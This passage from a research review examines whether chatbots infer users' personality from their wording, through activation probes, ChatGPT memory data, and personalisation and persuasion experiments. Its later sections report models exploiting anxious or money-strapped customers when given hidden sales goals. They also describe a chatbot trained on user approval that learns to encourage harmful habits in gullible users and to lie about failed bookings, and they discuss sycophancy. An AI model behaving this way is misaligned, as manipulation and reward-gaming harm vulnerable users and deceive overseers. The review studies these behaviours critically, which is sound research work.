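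The model's accuracy did not clearly differ between the two prompts, as it might have if the model had really switched to a different kind of evidence. The published counts imply that it labelled 60% of the students correctly with the ordinary prompt and 55% with the linguistic one, a difference that could easily be chance. Labelling every student "low" would have scored 56%. Across the five models, neither prompt was consistently more accurate. With the ordinary prompt, the model was right about as often when it cited language (60%) as when it cited topics (62%).

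Even the 68% may be too high. One explanation was counted as linguistic even though it was mostly about the student's choice of topic (the post lacked "social or outgoing language" and focused on academic interests).

The order of the answer is another reason for doubt. The response format put the label before the justification, and GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason separately before it answers, so it had probably settled on "high" or "low" before it wrote any explanation.

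A model's stated reason for a rating can still suggest what to test. If the stated reason for rating someone as neurotic is that they used "I" so often, a researcher can remove half of the uses of "I", leave the rest of the message unchanged, and have the model rate it again. If the rating stays the same over many such messages, the stated reason was probably wrong.

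## How chatbots form and keep a profile of the user

During a chat, a chatbot can hold a profile of its user in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the conversation. Between chats, it can hold the profile in memory, text that the company stores and later feeds back to the model. Researchers have found traces of personality in activations but haven't shown that chatbots use them. Memory is easier to study because it is in plain language. It mostly records what people said about themselves, with little sign so far of anything inferred from how they said it.

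### Reading a trait from activations

Each layer of a language model turns every word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. In Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, the list has 3,584 numbers. Some weighted sum of these numbers might rise and fall with the user's neuroticism, even if no single number does. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a sum.

To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model and copy the activations at a chosen layer, leaving the model itself unchanged. For a trait with two labels, "high" and "low", the probe calculates

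P(high) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. If w·h + b is 1.4 for a new text, the probe's estimated probability of "high" is 80%.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit 200 training texts perfectly even with random labels, so only its accuracy on new texts counts. Even high accuracy on new texts can mislead, because the activations come from the user's words and the probe can succeed by detecting words that reveal the answer.

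### TalkTuner and the wording problem

In the best-known work on how chatbots profile users, Chen and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it. It uses probes trained on the model's activations to identify the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not personality. One set of probes, trained on activations recorded after a prompt that asked the model about the user, reached accuracies of 94% to 98%. A second set, used to steer the model's replies, was trained on activations from the end of the user's message and reached 91% to 96%.

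*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which rechecks published claims based on probes, tested whether these results needed a language model. The researchers trained a classifier only on single words, pairs of words and short strings of characters from the same conversations. It scored 91% to 98% using just the users' messages. The users were role-played, and someone playing a character of a given age or class will probably put plenty of clues in the text.

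The recheck also scored each probe on how much it improved on predictions from the wording alone, with 0 meaning no improvement. The probes that followed a question about the user scored .11 for age, .27 for gender, .14 for socioeconomic status and −.24 for education. The steering probes all scored below zero. The model, Llama-2-Chat, may still represent its users internally, but these accuracies can't establish that it does.

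Personality could be a better test than gender because, as the word-count studies showed, wording reveals much less about it. A personality probe that clearly beat a classifier trained on the same words would be more informative than 98% accuracy on gender.

### Probes for personality

In the closest attempt, *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained five probes on persuasive conversations, one for each Big Five trait of the person being persuaded. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each label, and the activations came from Llama-3.2-3b, a small open model. The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations, averaging 20 turns, in which one participant asked another to donate to charity. These conversations came with human Big Five scores to check the probes against.

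The probes predicted extraversion slightly better than prompting a model did, but they were worse at predicting conscientiousness and agreeableness. No method was best for every trait, which Jaipersaud and colleagues attributed to how little a short conversation reveals about personality.

Their scoring method also makes success hard to recognise. They converted each probability to the questionnaire's scale with the formula 1 + 4P, so an 80% chance of "high" became a score of 4.2. But the probability measures confidence rather than degree, and a probe could assign a high probability of "high" to someone who is only slightly extraverted. They then measured the average squared error, which is low for any trait on which people differ little. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, for example, giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 0.49. The best possible predictor with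 a correlation of r would reduce that to 0.49 × (1 − r²), which is 0.48 at r = .12 and 0.40 at r = .44. A method that learned nothing about individuals could therefore look almost as good as one that learned a fair amount.

The probes may also have measured mood or tone, because the scores changed more than personality does in a few minutes. In one conversation, the neuroticism score dropped to the minimum of 1.0 when the person agreed to donate, and the agreeableness score fell sharply when the person asked a clarifying question. In another, the neuroticism score was highest while the person was refusing to give.

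The probe's readings of low agreeableness or high neuroticism in turns three to five flagged many of the people who would not be persuaded. But if the probe scores a refusal as disagreeable, it can flag these people without detecting anything about their character. Detecting refusals may be more useful to a persuader anyway. The probe also adds little extra computation, because the model already has to compute the activations to write its reply.

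Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, reported more encouraging results with a different method. They started from 385 pairs of opposites, such as "cowardly" and "brave", on which millions of volunteers had rated fictional characters. For each pair:

1. Qwen 2.5-7B played characters known for one of the two qualities and responded to ten scenarios designed to bring out the difference.
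2. The researchers averaged the activations for each quality and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space that points from "cowardly" to "brave".
3. They ran other characters' quoted lines through the model and measured how closely the activations lined up with that direction.

The third step used 256 characters who had not appeared in the first, each with at least 300 words of dialogue. Their lines contained almost no explicit trait words, so the method couldn't rely on spotting words like "brave". For each character, Geng and colleagues correlated the model's profile with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation was .40 on the 195 better-defined pairs and .33 on all 385.

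This .40 isn't comparable with the .44 that GPT-4 achieved when it steered conversations towards personality, because the .44 compared different people on one trait, while the .40 compares different traits within one character. If most characters come across as more clever than stupid and more brave than cowardly, a model could get positive correlations for most of them by giving everyone the same typical profile. Geng and colleagues shuffled the traits 10,000 times and never matched their median correlation, but shuffling also scrambles the typical profile, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation.

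Qwen may also have recognised some of the characters, a problem that doesn't arise with a chatbot's users. The characters' lines came from Wikiquote, the sort of website that ends up in training data, and famous quotations appear all over the internet.

About 7% of the characters had negative correlations, and Geng and colleagues found that these were characters whose speech misrepresents them. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly and came out as cold, while the volunteers saw him as warm. An anxious user who writes brisk, businesslike messages might be misread the same way. The dialogue kept all its other content words, so the study doesn't show whether the activations reflected function words.

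### A readable trait may go unused

Geng and colleagues state that they did not test whether the model uses the structure they found. A network computes a great deal that never affects its output, so a trait can be readable from the activations and play no part in the reply. To find out whether it matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens. They add a multiple of the trait's direction to the activations,

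h′ = h + αd,

where d is the direction and α sets the size of the change, and then check whether the reply shifts as it would for a different kind of user. Almost any large change to the activations will alter the reply somehow, so the test needs a control. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), which covers 13 user attributes in three open models, includes a random baseline for this purpose.

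The most thorough work of this kind is *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), by Choi, Huang and colleagues at the AI research group Transluce. They defined what a model believes about a user by how the model behaves. If someone asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress, it counts as believing that the user is a woman. They then trained a second language model to answer questions about the first model's activations, such as what gender it takes the user to be.

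On real conversations, the second model's answers matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot directly. They matched the chatbot's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, which suggests that the method recovers the chatbot's own guess, including its mistakes.

Choi and colleagues also found that they could often read an attribute from the activations of one middle layer, but could reliably change the model's behaviour only by working with all the layers at once. This is direct evidence that a probe can succeed on activations without guaranteeing that they cause the model's behaviour.

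The evidence from real chats is limited to gender and to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. For other attributes, the researchers couldn't find questions that revealed the model's belief about the user without biasing it. When they asked for a story about the user, for example, the main character was nearly always female. Personality would probably be harder to test, because few everyday questions have different answers for conscientious and careless people.

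A profile in activations may also be unstable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that what directions for concepts such as factuality represent can change a lot during a conversation. Adding the same direction to the activations at different points could have very different effects. The study didn't cover user traits, but its results suggest that a personality probe trained on opening messages may be unreliable an hour into a chat.

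### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

Activations from one chat don't carry over to the next. To remember a user, a chatbot system must store text, either the old conversations or notes about them. Notes leave out most of the user's style. A note such as "User has a fear of failure" is in the model's words, so it doesn't preserve the user's pronouns and articles. Such notes would include a trait inferred from function words only if the model had already inferred it and written it down.

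*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's notes contain. The researchers used Prolific, a website for research participants, to recruit people who had had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations over at least 90 days. The participants used their legal right to a copy of their data and donated their ChatGPT histories. The study covers 80 of them, mostly from Europe and the United States, and 58 were men.

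In these files, a tool called "bio" records each change to memory. Dash and colleagues traced each record to the user's message just before it and found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 people. In conversations that produced memories, about one message in eleven triggered a memory.

Only 84 of the 2,050 memories, or 4%, followed a message containing a word or phrase such as "remember", "store" or "note that". The researchers count the other 96% as saved without a request. A keyword search will miss some requests, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and wrongly count some messages that happen to contain "remember", but it would have to be wrong very often to change the finding that ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked.

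GPT-4o then sorted the memories by content. It found personal data, as defined by the EU's data protection law, in 28% of them, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. It found a more sensitive class of data, which includes health data, in 7%. Both figures are rough, because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100.

### What counts as psychological information

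Dash and colleagues report that 52% of the ChatGPT memories contain psychological information, which they define much more broadly than personality. They counted a memory as psychological if it fitted at least one of seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. The table lists the categories with examples from the study. The last column multiplies the published share by 52%.

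| Category | Example of what a memory recorded | Share of psychological memories | Share of all memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | Wants to make meaningful changes in his life | 73% | 38% |
| Intentions | Plans to work on self-regulation | 16% | 8% |
| Emotions | Feels lonely at times despite friends and family | 14% | 7% |
| Beliefs | Relies on ChatGPT's advice, with little access to doctors | 11% | 6% |
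| Knowledge | Didn't know what a Gantt chart was | 7% | 4% |
| Percepts (experiences) | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down | 7% | 4% |
| Non-literal communication | Compares their hair to a basket of bananas | 2% | 1% |

Some memories fit several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The coding was fairly reliable, as GPT-4o's labels matched the human annotators' 93% of the time.

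Desires include preferences, so a note that someone likes short answers could count as psychological. None of the seven categories is a lasting personality trait. Dash and colleagues similarly place most of these memories between passing moods and stable traits. They suggest that a chatbot needs information about a person's goals to be helpful over time, whereas an advertising platform needs only their broad interests.

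For persuasion, a person's goals may well be more useful to know than their traits. Someone who wants to sell a course to a person who fears failure gains little from also knowing that person's neuroticism score.

### What people said or how they said it

Dash and colleagues also traced the sources of the memories and describe 84% as directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure may be too high, because it measures how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's history, and words like "the", "to" and "is" appear in anyone's. The overlap falls to 47% when a memory is compared only with the message that triggered it.

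In a second, more convincing check, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's messages. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and mostly agreed with them.

The published examples of inference are all based on the content of users' messages. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and the saved memory was that he wanted to improve his energy levels through diet.

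The study had no category for memories based on writing style. If ChatGPT had inferred from someone's use of pronouns that they were anxious, the person wouldn't have stated this in their messages, so the memory would probably have been counted among the 9% with weak or no support. Some of that 9% has a simpler explanation, such as an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Memories based on style must therefore have been rare, if there were any.

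### Health information and larger samples

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the study of donated histories from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, applied a similar analysis to health. It examined 7,051 memory logs from 766 users, with each log combining the memories from one conversation. It checked for user requests with a list of trigger phrases in several languages, allowing for typos, and found that 95% of the logs were created without one.

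It reports health information in 41% of the memory logs, about twice the rate in conversations. However, 62% of those logs mainly contained "socio-demographic proxies", meaning details such as age, gender or occupation. The other figures in the study show a much smaller difference between memory and conversations:

| | Conversations | Memory logs |
|---|---|---|
| Any health information, broadly defined | 21.3% | 41.1% |
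| Any privacy risk above the lowest score | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| High or extreme privacy risk | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Mainly about symptoms | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Mainly about stigmatised conditions | 1.7% | 1.9% |

These numbers don't support the study's claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. Its examples better support the concern that memory can turn a temporary state into a lasting attribute. In one, a question about a cough and a slight fever became a note that the user has a persistent cough. A bad week could similarly become "User struggles with anxiety", and a later chat would start from that description.

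Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives a quick analysis of 12,112 memories, also from 766 users. The matching number and countries suggest that these are the same people, so this isn't independent confirmation. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, and only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them to be saved. The more sensitive memories included one user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder, which the user had stated themselves. Details about other identifiable people, such as spouses and children, appeared in 5.8% of the memories.

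### How ChatGPT's memory works now

All three analyses describe separate notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, but OpenAI has since moved to a different design. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company launched saved memories in April 2024. A year later it added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on past chats without a cue such as "remember this". In June 2026 it began to roll out a new version that relies mainly on this process. The process combines information from many conversations and revises it over time, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one.

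The percentages above therefore may not apply to the current system. They were incomplete even for the period they covered, because the "bio" records contain saved notes and would leave out whatever the first version of dreaming drew from chat history.

OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists the sources ChatGPT may draw on as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for relevant material when it is likely to improve a reply. If it retrieves a user's old messages word for word, the model also receives the user's function words, which a short summary would have left out. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the original wording the model receives.

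Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, switch memory off, or use a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. In some accounts they can also return to the older list of notes. But the summary leaves things out, and the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that influenced the reply. Selecting "Don't mention this again" leaves the underlying chat in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it.

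OpenAI's pages also differ on whether ChatGPT remembers sensitive information. One help page says ChatGPT is trained not to "proactively" remember details such as health unless the user asks. The current memory page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. The donated histories are more consistent with this warning.

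## Whether models adapt to inferred traits without being asked

Chatbots adapt to what users reveal about themselves without being asked to. In one large experiment, most models given only a sales goal used a customer's anxiety or money worries to pursue it. But those customers had described their situation outright, and no published study appears to show a chatbot changing how it persuades someone because of a trait it inferred from function words.

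### What counts as unprompted adaptation

Adaptation is unprompted if a model's reply changes with a cue about the user's psychology while the request stays the same, and neither the user nor the operator (the business that deploys the chatbot) asked for the change. For example, if an operator only tells its chatbot to sell a premium plan and the chatbot handles nervous customers differently, that adaptation is unprompted. It would be prompted if the operator's instructions told the chatbot to use the customer's fears.

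Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, define implicit personalisation as a model inferring a user's background from implicit cues and tailoring its response to that background, which can be demographic as well as psychological.

Some of this is harmless. Suppose a hesitant customer asks a gym's chatbot whether to cancel their membership:

| Grade | What the hesitation changes | Example |
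|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | The wording | The reply copies the customer's "maybe" and "I guess" |
| Support | The tone | The reply adds a reassuring sentence to the usual advice |
| Changed advice | The answer | The reply recommends staying, though a confident customer would hear "cancel" |
| Exploitation | The answer, for someone else's benefit | The reply promises that an annual plan will end the worry |

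A chatbot can use almost the same words to support a customer as to exploit one. "This sounds stressful, so let's keep it simple" is kind if the simple option suits the customer, but manipulative if the chatbot is following instructions to sell that option. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what the chatbot would have recommended without those instructions.

### Mirroring function words

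People tend to copy each other's function words in conversation, mostly without noticing. ChatGPT does it more. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. For each category of words, the score is

P(reply contains the category, given that the message before it does) − P(reply contains the category).

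If half of all replies contained a negation, a score of .213 would mean that 71% of replies to messages with a negation also contained one. The table shows the scores for English.

| Category | ChatGPT copying users | Users copying ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negations | .213 | .081 |
| Personal pronouns | .086 | .048 |
| Articles | .041 | .028 |
| Prepositions | .022 | .018 |
| Average of nine function-word categories | .068 | .035 |
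| Common nouns | .442 | .141 |

ChatGPT copied its users more than they copied it in all eight languages that Blevins examined. The users copied ChatGPT about as much as people copied each other in two collections of human conversations, where the average scores were between .020 and .036. The scores showed no consistent trend over a conversation, so ChatGPT didn't gradually learn a user's style.

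The scores probably exaggerate how much ChatGPT responds to style. Someone who asks why their code doesn't run will get an answer about why it doesn't run, so both messages contain a negation because of the topic. The formula also doesn't account for length. Long messages contain more categories of words than short ones, and if they also get longer replies, message and reply will match more often for that reason alone.

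In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen open models (versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3) replace one speaker's turns in radio interviews, film scripts and everyday dialogues, then compared the models' replies with the original human ones. For each category of function word, they scored the match between its rate in a message, a, and its rate in the reply, b, as 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), so a message with 10% articles and a reply with 6% would score .75. Averaged over the categories, the models' replies matched the previous turn better than random utterances did in 44 of 48 comparisons. For individual categories, the models' replies scored significantly higher than the original human replies in 10% to 56% of cases.

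Models trained only to predict text generally mirrored more than versions further trained to follow instructions. This suggests that mirroring is mostly a by-product of prediction, because the most likely continuation of a conversation resembles what came before. If so, a model can copy "but" from the last message without representing anything about the writer's personality. There is weak evidence from Reddit that successful replies share more stopwords with the original post, so mirroring might help a persuader even without a profile of the writer.

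OpenAI's newer models may mirror less. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) analysed 576 model-generated conversations between high- and low-status characters, and reports linguistic coordination in every model tested except the GPT models, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The GPT models did show the largest differences between the two characters' use of first-person pronouns, so they have apparently learned that pronouns vary with status. But writing a low-status character is a different task from answering a user, so the result doesn't show that these models treat someone who often says "I" as low in status.

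### Answers that change with demographic cues

Most experiments on implicit personalisation use demographic cues. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and followed each with the same set of questions. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. They then compared the answers of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, across the original users' demographic groups.

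Both models' answers varied with the user's ethnicity and gender in all five areas. In some areas, they gave significantly different answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. For example, they recommended lower salaries to non-White users, and their answers to factual questions leaned more conservative for older users.

With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The average shifts on the yes-or-no questions were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to at most about 52.5%. The average shifts in salaries were at most a few hundred dollars. Shifts of this size could matter across millions of users, but an individual would be unlikely to notice one.

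Kearney and colleagues call the cues sociolinguistic, but whole conversations include topics as well as style. If older people in the sample talked more about pensions or religion, the models could have responded to those topics. The demographic groups may also differ in personality or mood, which the study did not measure.

Dialect is a cue closer to function words, because some of its markers are grammatical. In African American English, "she be working" can mean that she works regularly. Kearney and colleagues summarise research in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in this dialect than for those who wrote standard American English. In other research, dialect did not significantly change which places and universities models recommended. Dialects also differ in vocabulary and spelling, and they indicate ethnicity and region rather than personality,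 so these results are weak evidence on whether models adapt to personality traits inferred from function words.

Other experiments use stereotypical cues. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) put such cues into synthetic conversations and found that models inferred demographic attributes from them. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five-turn dialogues in which the chatbot's turns were fixed and the user's differed only in cues to race, gender or age. The cues include food, hobbies and cultural references, all of which are conversation content rather than function words.

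Style can also change a model's answers when the facts stay the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) varied the gender and language style of medical case descriptions while keeping the clinical content consistent. Models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. However, the style changes involved far more than function words.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) comes closest to testing function words. It takes 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and, without changing the task, adds language that women use more than men on average. The additions include hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", collective words such as "we" and "our", tag questions, and expressive adjectives. Because these are added together, the design can't isolate the effect of the pronouns. It also tests for a response to gender rather than to a psychological trait.

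### Answers that change with psychological cues

The experiments with psychological cues mostly use explicit statements. *Please Reach Out* (Rosellini and Mueller, 2026) gave eight models 840 hand-written prompts covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity. The models referred users to professional help far more often when a prompt disclosed mild symptoms than when it disclosed none. Most people would want this kind of unprompted adaptation, which serves the user.

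The results are more mixed when users ask for an interpretation. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 604 short accounts of ambiguous social events and asked for possible explanations. Each account came in three versions that described the same event: one without a disclosure, one disclosing symptoms of depression, and one disclosing symptoms of social anxiety.

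| Share of the models' first replies | No disclosure | Depression | Social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative explanations | 30.5% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| Interpretations that reflect well on the user | 18.2% | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Emotional support | 0.02% | 7.6% | 4.0% |

A user who mentioned depression therefore got more comfort, a slightly kinder picture of themselves and a bleaker account of what had happened. The bleaker account could harm the user, because people with depressive symptoms already tend to interpret ambiguous situations negatively. The change isn't exploitation, since nobody else benefits from it.

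Asking the model again had a larger effect than disclosing symptoms. Fong and colleagues scored each interpretation of the user as +1, 0 or −1, weighted it by how certain the wording was (from 1/3 for "possible" to 1 for high certainty), and averaged the results. Over four turns with no new evidence, the score rose from 3.8% to 17.7% when the user disclosed nothing and from 5.2% to 23.4% when the user disclosed social anxiety. An insecure person who keeps asking for reassurance would tend to get it, in increasingly certain terms.

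*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that models with access to personal data about a user gave more emotional validation on personal problems, but were less likely to accept the user's framing of those problems when asked open-ended questions about them. The researchers supplied the data, so the models didn't have to infer it.

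One cue in this research is a function word, the pronoun "I". Models are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and they agree more when the opinion is the user's own. *BASIL* (2025) found that adding the user's belief to a question moved models' stated beliefs significantly towards it, while attributing the belief to a third party had a much smaller effect. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested the wording directly by rewriting an expert's first-person opinion with "they" instead of "I". According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first-person version led to more sycophancy.

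Changing a pronoun can change a model's answer. However, the "I" in "I believe the answer is B" shows whose opinion it is, and a model can respond to that without inferring any trait. To show that models adapt to traits, researchers would have to vary how often someone says "I" in messages that express the same opinions.

### Models that have only a sales goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, provide the strongest evidence that models exploit psychological cues without instructions to do so. They tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. The procedure had four steps:

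1. The researchers asked the model 20 times which option it recommended, and kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one.
2. They made the other option the operator's goal, with one sentence in the hidden instructions: "Your objective in this conversation is to get the customer to" choose it.
3. They sent matched customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" or "I feel calm about this and can take my time".
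4. Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure.

In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal, but when given the goal of promoting the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as the reason to take it.

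A model with a sales goal will push harder on everybody, so Jiang and colleagues measured the extra exploitation of vulnerable customers:

targeting = (rise in exploitation with the vulnerable sentence) − (rise with the matched sentence).

Each rise is the rate with the goal minus the rate without it. For example, if exploitation went from 1% to 20% for anxious customers and from 1% to 13% for calm ones, the rises would be 19 and 12 percentage points, and targeting would be the difference between them, 7 points. The table gives the actual results for the nine open models combined.

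| Hidden instruction | Targeting of distress | Targeting of money worries |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 6.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Goal, to be kept hidden behind neutral advice | 0.4 points | 10.2 points |
| Goal with a points reward, plus reasoning about the customer's beliefs, wants and fears | 11.6 points | 15.8 points |

The first row is the clearest evidence that models adapt without being asked. The last instruction is almost a request for tailoring, so its larger numbers are less surprising. When told to sound neutral, the model stopped targeting distress, possibly because emotional appeals are hard to fit into neutral advice, while financial arguments were still easy to include.

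The models also used different tactics for different customers. In about 70% of the exploitative sentences aimed at distressed customers, they promised emotional relief. In those aimed at customers with money worries, they mostly recast the cost as a saving or an investment. Not every weakness increased exploitation. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject got slightly less of it than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

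Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers' distress or money worries. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies when given only the goal, but was less likely to exploit customers with money worries than those without. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell. The newest Gemini model tested showed targeting of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money worries.

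The labels are fairly reliable. Where two human annotators agreed, the judges' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time. But the customers are fictional and send only one message each. Money worries are a circumstance, and anxiety about this decision is a passing state, so neither is a psychological trait. The cue is also impossible to miss because it takes up a whole sentence.

Jiang and colleagues measured only what the assistants wrote, not how people responded. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model's covert incentive alone shifted people's choices nearly as much as explicit psychological strategies did.

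### Persuading simulated people in Ψ-Bench

A chatbot can pick up cues over several turns of conversation. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models in three kinds of conversation: debating an opinion, counselling someone with a psychological problem, and persuading someone to agree to an everyday request. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 played the other person in each conversation, using a detailed profile that the tested model couldn't see, and then scored the conversation from 1 to 9.

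In the published examples, persuaders succeeded when they picked up on what the other party had stated or implied. One simulated person complained that a protest "blocks traffic and bothers my friends". The persuader switched from abstract principles to the practical effects of protests, which got the person to reconsider. This is a kind of trait inference, because the complaint suggests a pragmatic outlook, but it relies on content words.

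A few examples can't show that detecting the cue caused the success. Han and colleagues ran a more systematic test by giving two persuaders different profiles of the other party. The table shows the average persuasion scores for one persuader, DeepSeek-v3.2.

| Profile given to the persuader | Debate | Counselling | Everyday request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 5.25 | 3.34 | 4.47 |
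| A very different person's | 5.17 | 5.44 | 3.08 | 4.56 |
| Inferred from the conversation by DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.64 | 5.48 | 3.42 | 4.85 |
| Inferred by a small model trained for the task | 5.70 | 5.64 | 3.82 | 5.05 |
| The true profile | 5.87 | 5.50 | 4.53 | 5.30 |

Profiles inferred from the conversation helped on average, but part of the gain did not depend on the profile being accurate. In counselling, a very different person's profile raised the score almost as much as the true one. In debates, it produced over 40% of the gain from the profile that DeepSeek-v3.2 inferred. Having any profile may lead a model to plan its arguments more carefully or sound more personal, and a language model acting as judge may score such responses higher. The wrong profile made results worse only in everyday requests.

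These gains also come from systems that the researchers built to profile the other party. The gains show that inferring a profile can help a persuader in a simulation, but not that a model told only to persuade would infer one.

Ψ-Bench uses function words indirectly. For the debates, Han and colleagues built the profiles from real people's Reddit histories, including their LIWC scores. The simulated people may therefore have some traits that a language model guessed from word counts, but nobody tested whether the persuaders detected them.

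A small study in which five people took part in 50 conversations gives the simulation some support. The persuader's scores with these people correlated moderately, at about .45 to .50, with its scores against simulated versions of them. DeepSeek-v3.2 judged both sets of conversations.

### Learning to target susceptible users

The models in the previous experiments had an explicit goal. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained only to win users' approval can learn to manipulate particular users. AI companies have an incentive to train on approval, because users provide ratings for free and satisfied users come back.

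All the users were simulated. In the main experiment, they told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, smoking or anger. Training repeated a simple cycle:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, replied to the users.
2. A second copy of the model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth as "thumbs down".
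4. They adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

Most users gave higher ratings to sound advice, but a minority, which Williams and colleagues call "gameable", gave higher ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The chatbot also saw notes about each user that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

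No one told the chatbot to look for gullible people. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit earns one point more than sound advice from a gameable user, and one point less from anyone else. If q is the probability that a user is gameable, given what the chatbot can see, then encouragement gains on average

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

points. With 2% gameable users and no way to tell them apart, that is a loss of 0.96 points per user, so training favours sound advice. Once a cue raises q above one half for some users, the highest-scoring behaviour is to encourage those users and nobody else.

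The cue can be arbitrary. In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues removed the word "gullible" and its equivalents, and divided users evenly into gameable and non-gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to manipulate people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which users were gameable. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

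In principle, then, training on approval could teach a chatbot to use function words as the cue, without anyone intending or knowing it. But function words are a far weaker cue than favourite colour, which separated the two groups perfectly. Suppose gameability correlates with a function-word score at .11, the average figure for personality traits in the pooled word-count research. Someone three standard deviations above average on that score would have only about a 4% chance of being among the most gameable 2%. The chatbot would gain by targeting such a person only if the extra approval from a gameable user were more than 20 times as large as the disapproval from any other user.

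If half of all users were susceptible to manipulation, even a weak cue would be enough to change whether a model treated a user as susceptible. Function words are therefore more likely to matter for common, mild susceptibilities, such as liking flattery, than for rare, severe ones. In either case, what users say about themselves would be a much stronger cue.

The training also changed the model's private reasoning before it answered, which nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings and backfired in others. A booking assistant that could no longer learn to lie about failed bookings learned to talk customers out of booking instead. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because it behaved normally with most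 people.

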